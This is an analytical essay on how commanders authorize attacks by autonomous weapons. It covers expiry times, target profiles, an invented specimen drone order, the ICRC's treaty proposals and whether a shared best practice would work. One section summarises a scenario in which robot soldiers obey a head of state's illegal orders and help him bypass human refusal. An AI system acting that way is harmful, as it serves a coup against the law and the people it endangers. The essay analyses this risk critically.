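Governments have a good reason to keep rules of engagement secret. An enemy commander who knew that drones would leave after six hours, or that they ignored wheeled vehicles, could wait six hours or send wheeled vehicles. This reason applies to the limits set for a particular operation. It applies much less to the minimum rank of an authorizer, or to whether a drone must have a working recall signal, because knowing either would hardly help the enemy.

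## What a shared practice on authorization would say

Armed forces have good reason to hide the limits they set for a particular operation, but they could agree openly on which kinds of limits every authorization should contain. Such an agreement would be a best practice, a written standard that is not legally binding but that practitioners expect one another to follow and others can use to judge them.

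The drone over the road shows how a best practice differs from a principle, a legal duty and a technical standard. In 2019 the GGE affirmed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but the commander can't work out from it whether six hours is too long. A commander who ignores the duty to take all feasible precautions violates IHL, but IHL doesn't specify how many hours an approval can last. A technical standard might require the drone's clock to stay accurate to within a second while the enemy jams satellite signals. A laboratory can test for that, but the standard wouldn't limit the length of an approval. A best practice could require every approval to have an expiry time and forbid anyone to extend it without a fresh look at the road. A commander who left out the expiry time might not break the law, but would have to explain why.

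*The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) describes a range of tools that governments already use for military technology, from hard law to soft instruments. A best practice is a soft instrument and doesn't replace hard law. A commander who followed one to the letter could still order an unlawful attack, for example by sending a drone with a ten-minute limit over a road full of refugees. The AutoPractices Project warns against confusing its best practices with obligations under IHL.

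### Limits on the weapon, the place and the human role

In June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC brought experts to Stockholm for two days to work through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. The resulting report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), concluded that the user of an autonomous weapon needs reasonable certainty about its effects where it is used, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. The report sorted the measures that make this possible into three groups.

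Controls on the weapon restrict the type of target, the target profile, the area, the duration, and the number and type of munitions. Planners can mark schools and hospitals in the software as places the weapon must not strike. A fail-safe can make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area. Boulanin and colleagues don't think a target profile is enough on its own, because sensors may not detect when a person or object gains or loses legal protection.

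Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon. At sea and in the air, forces can declare an exclusion zone and enforce it. On land they can use fences, warning signs and voice warnings. For the column, soldiers could close the road at the village and tell people to stay indoors. This might protect the villagers better than any software, but only if the commander's forces can reach the village. A warning to the villagers may also reach the enemy.

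The remaining controls work through the person operating or watching the weapon, who may be able to veto an attack, take over or switch the system off. How much this achieves depends partly on whether the person sees video or only a symbol on a radar screen, and on how long a command takes to reach the weapon, which can range from milliseconds to minutes. Boulanin and colleagues add that if people approve the machine's choices without scrutiny, an autonomous weapon could be "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

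They expect most attacks to need all three kinds of control, in proportions that depend on the weapon, the place and the user. When one kind is weak, the others have to be stricter. For instance, if the enemy may jam the link, users should assume that supervision will fail at some point, so they should narrow the target profile or add a fail-safe before launch. This advice is useful for drafting an authorization, but it doesn't specify how narrow the profile should be.

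### Decisions made before the order

A commander can use many of these limits only if someone built them into the weapon years earlier. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper from the IEEE Standards Association, the standards body of a large engineers' organization, traces these earlier decisions. It is meant to help people identify the technical work that legal compliance requires and determine who is responsible at each point. The table follows one feature of an imaginary drone, its time limit, through the framework's nine stages.

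| Stage | An illustrative decision about the time limit |
|---|---|
| Before development | The ministry decides that the drone must stop attacking after a set period |
| Research and development | Engineers build a clock that works without satellite signals |
| Procurement and acquisition | Officials reject a cheaper model whose timer the crew can't set |
| Testing and evaluation | Testers jam the drone and check that it still stops on time |
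| Education, training and human-system integration | Crews learn to set the timer and what the drone does when it runs out |
| Political and strategic considerations | The government caps approvals near villages at one hour |
| Operational-level command and control | Headquarters puts the cap into the rules of engagement |
| Tactical employment | The brigade commander sets 30 minutes for this attack |
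| Review, reuse or retirement | Analysts find that a drone attacked after its time was up, and ground the rest |

The stages can overlap or happen in a different order. Five activities continue throughout: evaluating legal, ethical and policy concerns; handing over responsibility and knowledge; training; testing and maintenance; and assessing risks.

This approach is in some tension with the SIPRI and ICRC report, in which Boulanin and colleagues criticize a tendency in the UN talks to give every phase of a weapon's life equal importance. They insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. The AutoPractices Project puts more weight on the early stages, and one of its collaborators warned that "at the use stage, it might be too late". Both can be right, because a commander can set a 30-minute limit on a drone only if engineers have given it a timer,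 and the timer won't protect anyone if the commander sets it to six hours without thinking about the traffic. But the judgement about a particular attack has to be made at the point of use, because an engineer can't know who will be on the road.

### How 49 people wrote a toolkit

The AutoPractices Project used the nine stages to organize its recommendations. Its researchers, at the University of Southern Denmark and elsewhere, recruited the 49 participants, who took part in a personal capacity. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the researchers held interviews and sent out a survey with open questions, such as which activities would harm human agency. They grouped the answers into eight themes and published them in an interim document (Nadibaidze (2025), in *Map of Practices*). The first theme is that AI should not replace human decisions on force or reduce them "to a veto or nominal approval".

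Participants in two workshops, one online and one in Odense, then discussed a draft of the map and worked through a scenario about a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles. One question was whether, when the swarm finds an object it can't identify and the operator recognizes it as harmless, the operator should be able to teach the swarm at once to ignore such objects. The alternative is to send the change back through testing, which takes longer but keeps the swarm's error rates fixed during the mission. The choice bears directly on authorization because, if a crew can change what the weapon counts as a target after the commander has approved it, the approval no longer describes what the weapon will do.

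The 21 workshop participants received a draft of the toolkit for comment. The final version, published in January 2026, contains 54 sets of practices.

This process gives good evidence of what informed people from varied backgrounds consider sensible. It doesn't show that armies following the toolkit make fewer mistakes, since nobody ran a trial. The researchers also chose participants for their expertise, and acknowledge that the text may not reflect every participant's views. However, defence organizations already apply many of the practices to other equipment, so following much of the toolkit would mean extending familiar habits to AI.

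The most relevant recommendations for a person authorizing an attack concern the following.

- **Defined circumstances.** Planners should decide early where, when and against what a system may operate, and commanders should keep it within those circumstances "to the extent possible". The qualification is realistic, but a commander in a hurry could use it to excuse almost anything.
- **Intervention matched to risk.** Riskier uses need more human intervention, such as slowing the system down, overriding it, waiting for better information, or having several operators review a targeting decision.
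- **Logging.** Forces should document the targeting process, in more detail for riskier systems. They should also collect data during use, as an airliner's black box does, including the viewpoints of the people involved.
- **Feedback to testers.** Users should keep evaluating a system and report back, especially if it collects new data and retrains itself in the field. The system the testers approved may otherwise differ from the one in use.

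Feedback is probably the recommendation most likely to be neglected in a war, when crews have little time to write reports. It also depends on people being willing to report problems. The AutoPractices Project therefore calls for organizations that reward honest feedback, though it can't supply a procedure for creating them.

### Writing the limits into rules of engagement

A toolkit does not bind a sergeant the way an order does. In November 2024 the Asser Institute in The Hague brought together legal, military and technical experts to discuss whether rules of engagement and other directives could control military AI. Jonathan Kwik and colleagues set out the results in the institute's policy brief *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025). The institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control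 military AI?* reports that they consider rules of engagement fundamental, but think AI also needs more flexible guidance that fits the particular context.

Drawing on Kwik's work, the AutoPractices Project suggests that, besides the rules of engagement, such limits could go in targeting doctrine, standard procedures, fragmentary orders (short orders that amend an existing one), and checklists and flowcharts for different levels of risk. Once a commander puts a limit into an order, soldiers in the commander's army must obey it, even though no international rule requires the limit.

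Ordinary rules of engagement rely on the judgment of the person applying them. A rule that permits attacks on enemy armoured vehicles in a sector works because a soldier will notice if one of them is carrying wounded people under a white flag. A drone may not detect this, so its rule has to spell out the limits that a soldier would apply without being told. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that the traditional system can handle autonomous weapons but may eventually have to replace rules for operators with rules for specific weapons.

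A headquarters with ten types of autonomous weapon and three kinds of terrain might need thirty sets of weapon-specific rules, and busy officers would not read them all. The rules of engagement could more practically set upper limits, such as one hour near a village, and leave the details within those limits to the order authorizing each attack.

### A specimen order for the column

The following order and its numbers are invented for illustration, and no army uses it. In this example, the commander has chosen supervision with power to stop, and a small crew watches the drones' video.

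| Line | Entry for the armoured column |
|---|---|
| Authorizer | Commander, 2nd Brigade, who has seen video of the road taken within the last 15 minutes. Nobody else may widen or extend this order. |
| Target profile | Tracked armoured vehicles with a turret. No attacks on people on foot. No changes to the profile during the mission. |
| Area | Three kilometres of road on the far side of the village, and 50 metres on either side. |
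| Start and expiry | Starts when a scout crew sees the column pass the quarry. Ends 30 minutes later. Lapses at 20:00 if the column hasn't come. |
| Maximum number of attacks | Six, with no more than two drones in the air at once. After the first attack, the supervisor checks what it hit before allowing another. |
| Civilian-harm limit | No attack if a possible civilian is within 150 metres of the target. |
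| Conditions for abort | Any supervisor stops the attack on seeing a civilian, a surrender or a wrong target, or if the video freezes. Only the commander may restart it. |
| Lost contact | No new attacks. The drone leaves the road and, after five minutes without contact, disarms itself and lands in a marked field. It may finish an attack if it is already diving at a vehicle the supervisor has seen. |
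| Record | The video the commander relied on and its age, the software version, every vehicle the drone selected, every stop and every loss of contact. A copy goes to the testers within three days. |

Naming the **authorizer** prevents an attack that everyone assumes somebody else approved. Under the specimen, preparing the drones to fly does not give permission to attack. In the Patriot case, readying the launchers was enough to make the battery fire on the American F/A-18.

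The target profile keeps the drone from attacking buses and tractors. The ban on changes during the mission stops a crew member from loosening the profile when the drone finds too few targets.

The **area** and the **expiry time** keep the commander's information about the road reasonably current. At 20 kilometres an hour, the lead vehicle needs nine minutes to cross the area and the last one follows eight minutes later, so a 30-minute approval leaves some margin. With the traffic assumed for that stretch of road (one civilian vehicle every eight hours on average), the chance that a new civilian vehicle enters the area during the approval is about 6 percent, and the chance that the drone mistakes one for a tank in that time is about 0.06 percent. For a six-hour approval of the original area with the loose profile, the chances were 95 and 26 percent. The new figures could be much higher if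 villagers flee from the column, which is one reason for the next three lines.

The **maximum number of attacks** keeps a single fault from being repeated. Six drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistake, and if the first one hits a farm vehicle, the check stops the other five from doing the same. Pausing for the check has a military drawback, since the remaining tanks may scatter or start shooting at the drones. Knowing the maximum also helps the commander judge proportionality beforehand, because it is hard to estimate the harm from an unknown number of attacks.

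The **civilian-harm limit** protects people near a correctly identified tank, whom even a perfect target profile would not account for. It can't replace the commander's judgement about proportionality. Boulanin and colleagues warn that relying too much on sensor data and programming can undermine the value judgements that IHL requires, and a fixed distance such as 150 metres encourages that overreliance. If the commander has reason to believe that a family is sheltering in a nearby ditch, an attack may be unlawful even though the video shows nobody within 150 metres.

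The **abort conditions** account for the pressure on supervisors as well as the information they have. A supervisor who had to ask permission to stop might hesitate, and the drone would attack in the meantime. The specimen therefore lets any supervisor stop the attack, but makes restarting it harder. Frozen video is an abort condition because a supervisor can't oversee an attack from an old picture.

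The **lost-contact** line prevents a supervised attack from becoming unsupervised by accident. It makes an exception for a drone already in its dive, because otherwise a signal lost in the last seconds would cancel the attack. If the enemy jams the whole stretch of road, the column gets through unless the commander signed an advance approval before launch.

The **record** lets reviewers distinguish a real approval from a nominal one afterwards. It would show whether the commander's information was minutes or years old and whether the supervisor ever stopped anything. A recorder inside an attack drone usually won't survive. The AutoPractices Project suggests that a black box could send its data to remote storage, but that requires a link, so the record will be least complete for drones that flew without one. The crew's station should at least store everything it receives.

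None of the nine lines would protect a column of friendly tanks that scouts had mistaken for the enemy. Friendly tanks also have tracks and turrets, so the drones would attack them in full compliance with the order. A working version would probably need a tenth line giving the location of friendly forces. The order also can't correct bad intelligence, but it requires the commander to state how old the intelligence is, which might have prompted someone to look again at the school in Minab.

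### How much supervision is enough

The specimen requires someone to watch the drones but doesn't say how many people, and the building blocks disagree or are silent about it. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robotic vehicles safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Under the formula, the commander needs five people when two drones are in the air, each carrying one payload, and 13 when all six are. Ukraine hopes autonomy will let one person run many drones, which an army that followed the formula could never achieve. But the formula is about safe operation in general, and doesn't estimate how many wrong targets those five people would catch.

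It isn't even settled that a human must always supervise the weapon. For weapons aimed at objects, Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, if limits on the weapon and the environment give the user enough certainty that civilians are safe. A military that sends unsupervised munitions after warships in a sea with no civilians could cite this, and so could one that uses them over land it wrongly believes is free of civilians. The AutoPractices Project treats human intervention as a spectrum that rises with risk, but leaves the thresholds to political decision-makers, so two governments could follow its toolkit and reach opposite decisions about the same drone.

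Boulanin and colleagues also question how much supervision achieves, because people tend to perform better when they actively control a system than when they supervise it. They suggest that keeping humans in direct control of targeting may be preferable except where human reactions are too slow, as with incoming missiles. *Map of Practices* suggests the same when it warns about reducing people to a veto. On this evidence, the commander at the road should approve each tank individually if the link is good enough. Most lines of the order would still be useful. It is harder to decide what to do when the link is bad or there are too few people, and the building blocks give little guidance on how weak supervision may become before the attack should not go ahead.

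### Whether people may be targets

The specimen's ban on attacking people on foot was a choice. In their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues thought that weapons aimed at people would probably need human supervision in all circumstances, and perhaps direct human control, which would mean they were not autonomous. That falls short of the ban the ICRC now wants. The AutoPractices Project gives a prohibition on anti-personnel weapons as an example of a boundary planners could set, but doesn't recommend that everyone set it.

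The practical argument for a ban is strong, because sensors that recognize a human shape provide little evidence of whether the person is a combatant or has just surrendered. Boulanin and colleagues add an ethical concern about human dignity, because the person who launched the weapon never decided to kill that particular individual. An army defending a trench might object that enemy infantry crossing a minefield are lawful targets, that civilians are very unlikely to be there, and that a ban would favour whichever side attacks on foot.

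Crewed vehicles complicate a rule against targeting people. Under the specimen order, a drone may kill the three or four people inside a tank but may not attack the soldier walking behind it. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid mistakes, because a turret and tracks are better evidence of a military target than a human outline is. It is hard to justify if the aim is to protect dignity, since the tank's crew have the same claim to it as the soldier on foot. Governments could therefore agree to the rule for different reasons, then disagree about whether it covers a crewed tank.

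## Who would have to agree, and whether the case for a shared practice holds

In the working paper it sent to the GGE in August 2026, the ICRC proposed a rule that would settle the case of the crewed tank. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted phrase is nearly the same as the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty against them. The rule would prohibit a drone that looks for the outline of a soldier, but not one that looks for tracks and a turret, even though the second drone would kill the tank's crew.

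This rule is only part of what the ICRC wants, and a shared practice on authorization would need support from other groups too.

### The ICRC's working paper

The paper responds to the GGE chair's July draft, which listed elements of a possible treaty. The ICRC considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations and asked states to keep four parts of it:

- the description of the weapon in paragraph 25;
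- the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, in particular the ban on using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires;
- the requirement of human judgement and control in paragraph 36, with its practical measures for carrying it out;
- the requirements in paragraphs 38 and 39 for the weapon's whole life, including tests in realistic and varied conditions.

The ban on unforeseeable effects would matter most to the brigade commander. A commander who couldn't say what a drone might hit over the next six hours would have to shorten the mission, shrink the area or choose another weapon. But the ICRC saw this ban as working together with the requirements, such as predictability, that states later removed from the text.

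The ICRC also asked for two additions, to keep the text from merely restating IHL. One is the ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also thinks police and other security forces might use them, although human rights law limits their use of force to cases where it is absolutely necessary and a last resort. And armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify the weapons.

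An army defending a trench could dispute the first of these reasons, but it would find the other two harder to dispute, because a weapon that recognizes people in front of a trench can also recognize them in a street.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude objects that are military only because of their use, purpose or location, such as a bus that soldiers have borrowed. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not.

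Under this rule the drone over the road could attack the tanks but not a civilian lorry that the enemy had borrowed to carry shells. The rule would also have barred an autonomous weapon from attacking the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if Ukrainian soldiers refuelled there. This is a real military disadvantage, because soldiers on both sides in Ukraine often travel in ordinary cars and vans, and a human would have to select each of these as a target. The disadvantage seems acceptable, since software is especially likely to confuse such vehicles with those of civilians.

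The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, accepts that crews oversee a warship's missile defences without approving each strike, and considers the risks at sea relatively limited, according to HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. He worries more about offensive weapons that search for targets, such as loitering munitions.

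The paper urged states to start negotiating a treaty in 2027. The November conference ended without a mandate to do so (Metro Libre's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas*). Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, then warned that autonomous weapons would become much harder to bring under control (Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026)).

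The ICRC can contribute legal expertise and a reputation for neutrality to a shared practice. It talks to armed forces on every side of a war, often in confidence, so it may hear about problems that campaigners and rival armies would not. That confidentiality also limits how much it can publish.

### What the other groups want and can offer

Campaign groups want a treaty and distrust alternatives. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called for negotiations limited to one year and said that further discussion to widen the consensus was not enough. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Like the ICRC, it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also fears that governments may neglect the broader importance of meaningful human control because the talks have concentrated so much on compliance with existing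 law. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that a treaty would bind its members to clear obligations.

These groups can collect testimony from survivors, whom an army may never interview, and can criticize a government in public without risking a military career. They generally know less about how a brigade staff works under fire.

Armed forces want to win, protect their own troops and keep their operational limits secret. They also strongly want weapons that do what the commander expects. Only they can turn a practice into orders, rehearse it in exercises and find out whether a tired crew can follow it. But people within an army may disagree. A legal adviser may want every approval to expire after a set time, while a procurement office under orders to field weapons quickly may think that requirement would cause delay.

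Engineers know how software fails and which limits an autonomous weapon can reliably enforce. They disagree about whether anyone should build these weapons, but those who would build them need requirements they can test. It is hard to write a specification for "appropriate human judgment" but easy to write one for "no new attacks after 30 minutes".

Doctors have played a smaller part in this debate. They could help judge whether a camera is likely to recognize a wounded soldier, and medical research on automation bias is already relevant to how people review a machine's suggestions. The ICRC set a precedent for involving them when it brought eye specialists together with military and legal experts to study the effects of blinding lasers, before states banned those weapons in 1995.

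Companies want contracts, clear requirements and limited liability. The ICRC appeals to these interests by arguing that new rules would give developers clarity, spare them costly redesigns, reduce their legal risks and promote shared standards across countries. Companies can contribute error rates and software histories that outsiders can't see, but trade secrets and agreements with military customers may prevent them from sharing this information.

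Some companies have avoided committing themselves on military work. Google gave up its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognizing objects in drone video, after its staff protested. It then published principles that ruled out work on weapons but left room for other military contracts. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, call these principles ambiguous, because it is almost impossible to know in advance which AI applications could become weapons. They found other companies equally reluctant to say on what conditions they would accept military work.

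### The argument for a shared practice

The case for bringing these groups together has five premises:

1. Present rules leave open what a proper authorization is.
2. No single group has the knowledge or standing to settle it.
3. Everyday practice sets the standard anyway.
4. Groups divided over a treaty can still agree on practice.
5. An agreed practice would change conduct.

The case needs all five. If armies would ignore the text, for example, it wouldn't help much that everyone had agreed on it.

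### Whether present rules leave a gap

Armed forces can answer that their existing procedures are adequate, and NATO's targeting process is thorough. Galliott and colleagues add that democratic countries' armed forces test new technology thoroughly before adopting it, under standards at least as demanding as civilian ones. They think critics too readily assume that these forces are unable or unwilling to control what they buy.

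Testing is valuable, but a drone that passes every trial can still attack a bus if a commander approves the wrong stretch of road. The American directive leaves it to other orders to set the authorizer's rank and how old their information may be, and IHL gives no figures. The ICRC concludes that IHL restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers".

The missing details may exist in classified orders, so the evidence supports only a narrower version of the premise, that there is no public rule, shared by several countries, on what a proper authorization contains. The lack of a shared rule still matters when allies fight together. If one country's brigade hands over a road to another's at noon, the incoming commander needs to know whether the drones already overhead will stop at the same time and for the same reasons. Good national procedures don't guarantee this if they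 differ between the two countries.

A shared practice could require an expiry time without fixing its length. Officers would still choose the length themselves, since no committee in Geneva can know whether 30 minutes is sensible on a particular road. An officer might defend the gap as useful discretion, but would lose only the discretion to set no limit.

### Who knows enough, and who has standing

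Outsiders usually lack operational knowledge and access to secrets. A doctor or a human rights researcher may propose a check that would take a crew two minutes when it has only 40 seconds. They also can't see the rules of engagement, so they may recommend something the army already does, or miss the rule that causes the problem.

Insiders also have blind spots. Stuart Russell recalls that when he asked how soon anyone could build autonomous weapons, arms-control groups, including Human Rights Watch, insisted that it would take 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some autonomy was probably achievable already (Russell (2022)). Russell judges that all the component technologies existed by 2015. The campaigners needed the engineers' technical knowledge to make a realistic estimate. The Patriot crews did have expert knowledge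 of their system, but their training hadn't prepared them for the false alarms that led to the deaths of friendly pilots.

Much of the work on a shared practice doesn't require secrets. Outsiders can help write a rule that an order must state the age of the commander's information, without seeing any actual orders. People with security clearances, such as military lawyers and auditors, can then check whether commanders follow the rule. The secrecy objection is stronger against outsiders who want to set numbers, such as the minimum distance between a tank and a civilian, because those numbers depend on warheads and tactics that armies keep secret.

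Whether an army has the standing to decide is a separate question from whether it knows enough. Even if it knew everything relevant, it would be deciding how much risk the villagers beside the road must bear for its own advantage. The villagers have no vote in that decision, and if they live in enemy territory, they have no influence over the government that makes it either. The ICRC and human rights groups don't formally represent them, but can at least present their interests to the people writing the rules.

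### When force needs fewer people

Another argument about standing concerns soldiers who refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even a dictator needs other people to fight, govern and work. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup, and some have. If autonomous weapons and robots fully replace soldiers, a head of state or a small group of officers needs far fewer people to agree.

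They expect pressure to make military systems obey the law, so they don't expect machines to be blindly loyal by default, but they worry about how that pressure might fail. In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival country leads military officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict. The robots may then obey him in some cases where doing so is illegal.

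An illegal order is more likely to meet a refusal when it takes more people to carry out. Suppose it takes 100 soldiers, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If three people with autonomous weapons can do the same job, the chance is 0.95^3, or about 86 percent. These figures are illustrative, and one refusal often isn't enough to stop an order. Soldiers also watch each other, so a few refusals may spread through a unit, or fear may keep everyone obedient.

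There are good reasons to be careful with this argument. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and say that the risk depends on capabilities far beyond those of 2025. The drones over the road still need people to launch, arm and repair them. Human soldiers have also obeyed many criminal orders, and a machine programmed to reject unlawful targets might sometimes do better than a frightened conscript. Unlike a conscript, however, the machine will refuse only if the people who control its software let it.

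The argument partly supports the view that armed forces shouldn't settle authorization rules alone. Senior leaders gain power when fewer subordinates must agree, so they have an interest in the outcome that a legislature or an outside auditor doesn't share. Reserving every approval for the highest ranks is also dangerous because, across an entire force, it removes the people who might say no, even though it may look cautious for a single air strike.

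Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments buy those systems from several suppliers. A practice for battlefield orders can help only a little, for instance by naming the authorizer, capping the number of weapons under one approval and keeping a record that the authorizer can't delete. Someone planning a coup would ignore a non-binding text. Preventing a coup requires constitutional limits and technical controls that the leader can't switch off.

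### Practice as a standard and as an excuse

In Bode's account of air defence, habit sets a standard that nobody negotiated. She extends this account to loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries have in service. Most manufacturers say that a human approves or supervises the attacks, but many also hint that the weapons could attack without one. According to the AutoPractices Project, some current practices already lead people, unintentionally, to accept a weaker human role.

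This account of how habits form is convincing, but states sometimes abandon even established habits. Armies routinely laid anti-personnel mines for decades before the 1997 treaty, and most states then gave them up. Practice therefore sets the standard only as long as no effective law overrides it, and campaigners want such a law.

They also have reason to fear that an agreed practice would legitimise weapons that states should ban. A government that follows a respected code can say its weapons are under control and a treaty is unnecessary. Some academics already treat regulation as the alternative to a ban. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argued that the time to discuss full bans seemed increasingly past, and that the conversation should turn to responsible development and proliferation. Galliott and colleagues go further and propose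 ethical principles instead of a pre-emptive ban.

Galliott and colleagues make four arguments against a ban. It would delay uses of military AI that could reduce casualties. It would hamper research into making military and civilian systems trustworthy. Its definitions would be too vague to enforce, which would hold up useful diplomacy. And it would leave development to people in militias and secret programmes who feel less obligation to be careful.

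These arguments work better against a ban on all military autonomy than against the ICRC's proposal. A rule against autonomous weapons that target people is fairly precise and would still allow missile defence. Enforcement is still a problem, because a software update could give a drone new types of target and an inspector might never see it. But a voluntary practice would also be hard to check for the same reason, so the difficulty of enforcement is no reason to prefer one.

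The history of mines offers evidence both for and against the claim that a shared practice blocks a ban. In 1996 states tightened the CCW's rules on mines, for example by requiring some mines to deactivate themselves after a time. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines followed a year later, so the CCW's weaker rules didn't prevent it. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan accepted the CCW rules and never joined the ban. Having the weaker rules may have made it easier for them to stay out.

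A practice could reduce this danger by leaving out weapons whose legitimacy is in dispute and applying only to weapons aimed at objects. Including a procedure for approving drones that hunt people would suggest that such attacks are acceptable as long as the procedure is followed. The practice could also state that following it doesn't prove that a weapon or an attack is lawful. Campaign groups could then comment on the text without endorsing it. Some would probably still refuse, and they would be right that governments could cite the practice selectively.

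### Seven researchers and a roadmap

The best evidence that people who disagree about a ban can agree on practice is *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2019. Seven researchers wrote it: Ronald Arkin, Leslie Kaelbling, Stuart Russell, Dorsa Sadigh, Paul Scharre, Bart Selman and Toby Walsh.

Their starting points differed a lot. Arkin, a roboticist, told Communications of the ACM that he opposed a total ban and preferred a moratorium until people understood the weapons better. Russell had signed a 2015 open letter, reproduced in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive.

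They nevertheless agreed on a roadmap that included a temporary, renewable moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. The time limit probably helped, since it let Arkin and Russell support the same step without settling whether a ban should be permanent. The roadmap's principles for human involvement require the people who start an attack to understand the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. They also require the attack to be limited in space, time, type of target and means.

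These limits are close to the main lines of the specimen order for the column, so the agreement was fairly specific. But it did not settle how long or how large an attack may be, which are the details a commander and a campaigner would argue about. All seven spoke only for themselves, so their agreement did not require any army to change an order or any campaign group to give up a demand.

### The Rio Seminar and the REAIM summits

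The Brazilian foreign ministry organized the Rio Seminar at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro on 20 February 2020. Speakers included American, Russian and Chinese officials as well as people from the ICRC, Human Rights Watch, industry and universities. *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published by FUNAG, the ministry's publishing foundation, collects their separate papers. The participants exchanged views but did not adopt a common standard.

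In a working paper for the GGE that August, Brazil proposed that states share their best practices, including rules of engagement, chains of command and measures for accountability. It also suggested networks of legal experts and government officials, and meetings with industry, scientists and the military. It listed corporate codes of conduct, programming benchmarks and shared military doctrines among the methods that could supplement legal texts. Brazil saw this "bottom-up" work as a way to build confidence and eventually reach a treaty, so it didn't have to choose between a practice and a ban. But the states most opposed to a treaty might have been reluctant to join a process whose declared purpose was to produce one.

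Governments themselves have endorsed documents at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and Russia was absent. The Call included a commitment to human oversight of military AI, as Bode notes, but did not specify what that oversight must involve. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments supported a somewhat more concrete Blueprint for Action, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

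Governments may have dropped out partly because the texts became more demanding. But relations between Washington and its European allies had also worsened by 2026, and a government can refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to the wording. Whatever the reasons, REAIM is at best evidence that the major military powers once accepted a general practice on authorization, which doesn't establish that they will accept a detailed one.

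The AutoPractices Project's toolkit is more detailed than anything governments endorsed at these summits, and its participants came from every region of the world. But they took part in a personal capacity, so the toolkit is not an agreement between institutions. For example, the participation of Neil Davison, a lead author on the 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC, doesn't commit the ICRC to the toolkit.

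### Agreement that changes nothing

These attempts suggest that individuals can agree on useful detail, while governments have agreed mainly on general statements. If so, institutions negotiating a practice may settle for whatever every army already does. The GGE's text, for example, lost its predictability requirement even though it wasn't binding. A practice written by consensus might require only that commanders exercise appropriate care.

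One remedy is to give up on unanimity and have a smaller group of armed forces adopt a detailed text that others could join later. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) found that new processes and hybrid approaches were gaining ground alongside the CCW, although the CCW remained the main forum. NATO members would be a natural starting point because they already share targeting procedures and have to fight together. But Russia and China, whose weapons worry many of those members most, would have no part in writing the text and little reason to adopt it.

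Even a text that records only what armies do now could have some value if it is specific. If every army in the group already puts an expiry time on its approvals, writing this down would require no change today. But it would make an army that later drops the limit easier to criticize, and a legal adviser could cite it when a commander wants an open-ended approval. A text that calls only for appropriate care is too vague to help in either case.

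Campaigners may still decide that the effort isn't worth their time. Stop Killer Robots wants governments to reach further agreement through treaty negotiations, and a separate process could draw diplomats and experts away from them. But the campaign also calls the GGE's text a starting point for rules on meaningful human control, and the ICRC wants to keep that text's practical measures for human judgement. The two sides of the treaty dispute therefore agree on some of the content. They differ more on whether it should be binding, and on whether agreeing to a voluntary version first would help or delay a treaty.

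The premise that divided groups can agree on practice therefore holds for individuals but remains unproven for institutions. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* urges states to be as open as possible about their positions. Armed forces could do this in a modest way by publishing which lines of an authorization order they already require, without the values they enter.

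### Whether an agreed practice would change conduct

States under pressure may ignore a practice even if they helped to write it. They sometimes abandon binding treaties as well. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which they had joined in peacetime, because they feared a Russian attack. A non-binding practice is easier to abandon, because a government doesn't have to give notice or explain itself.

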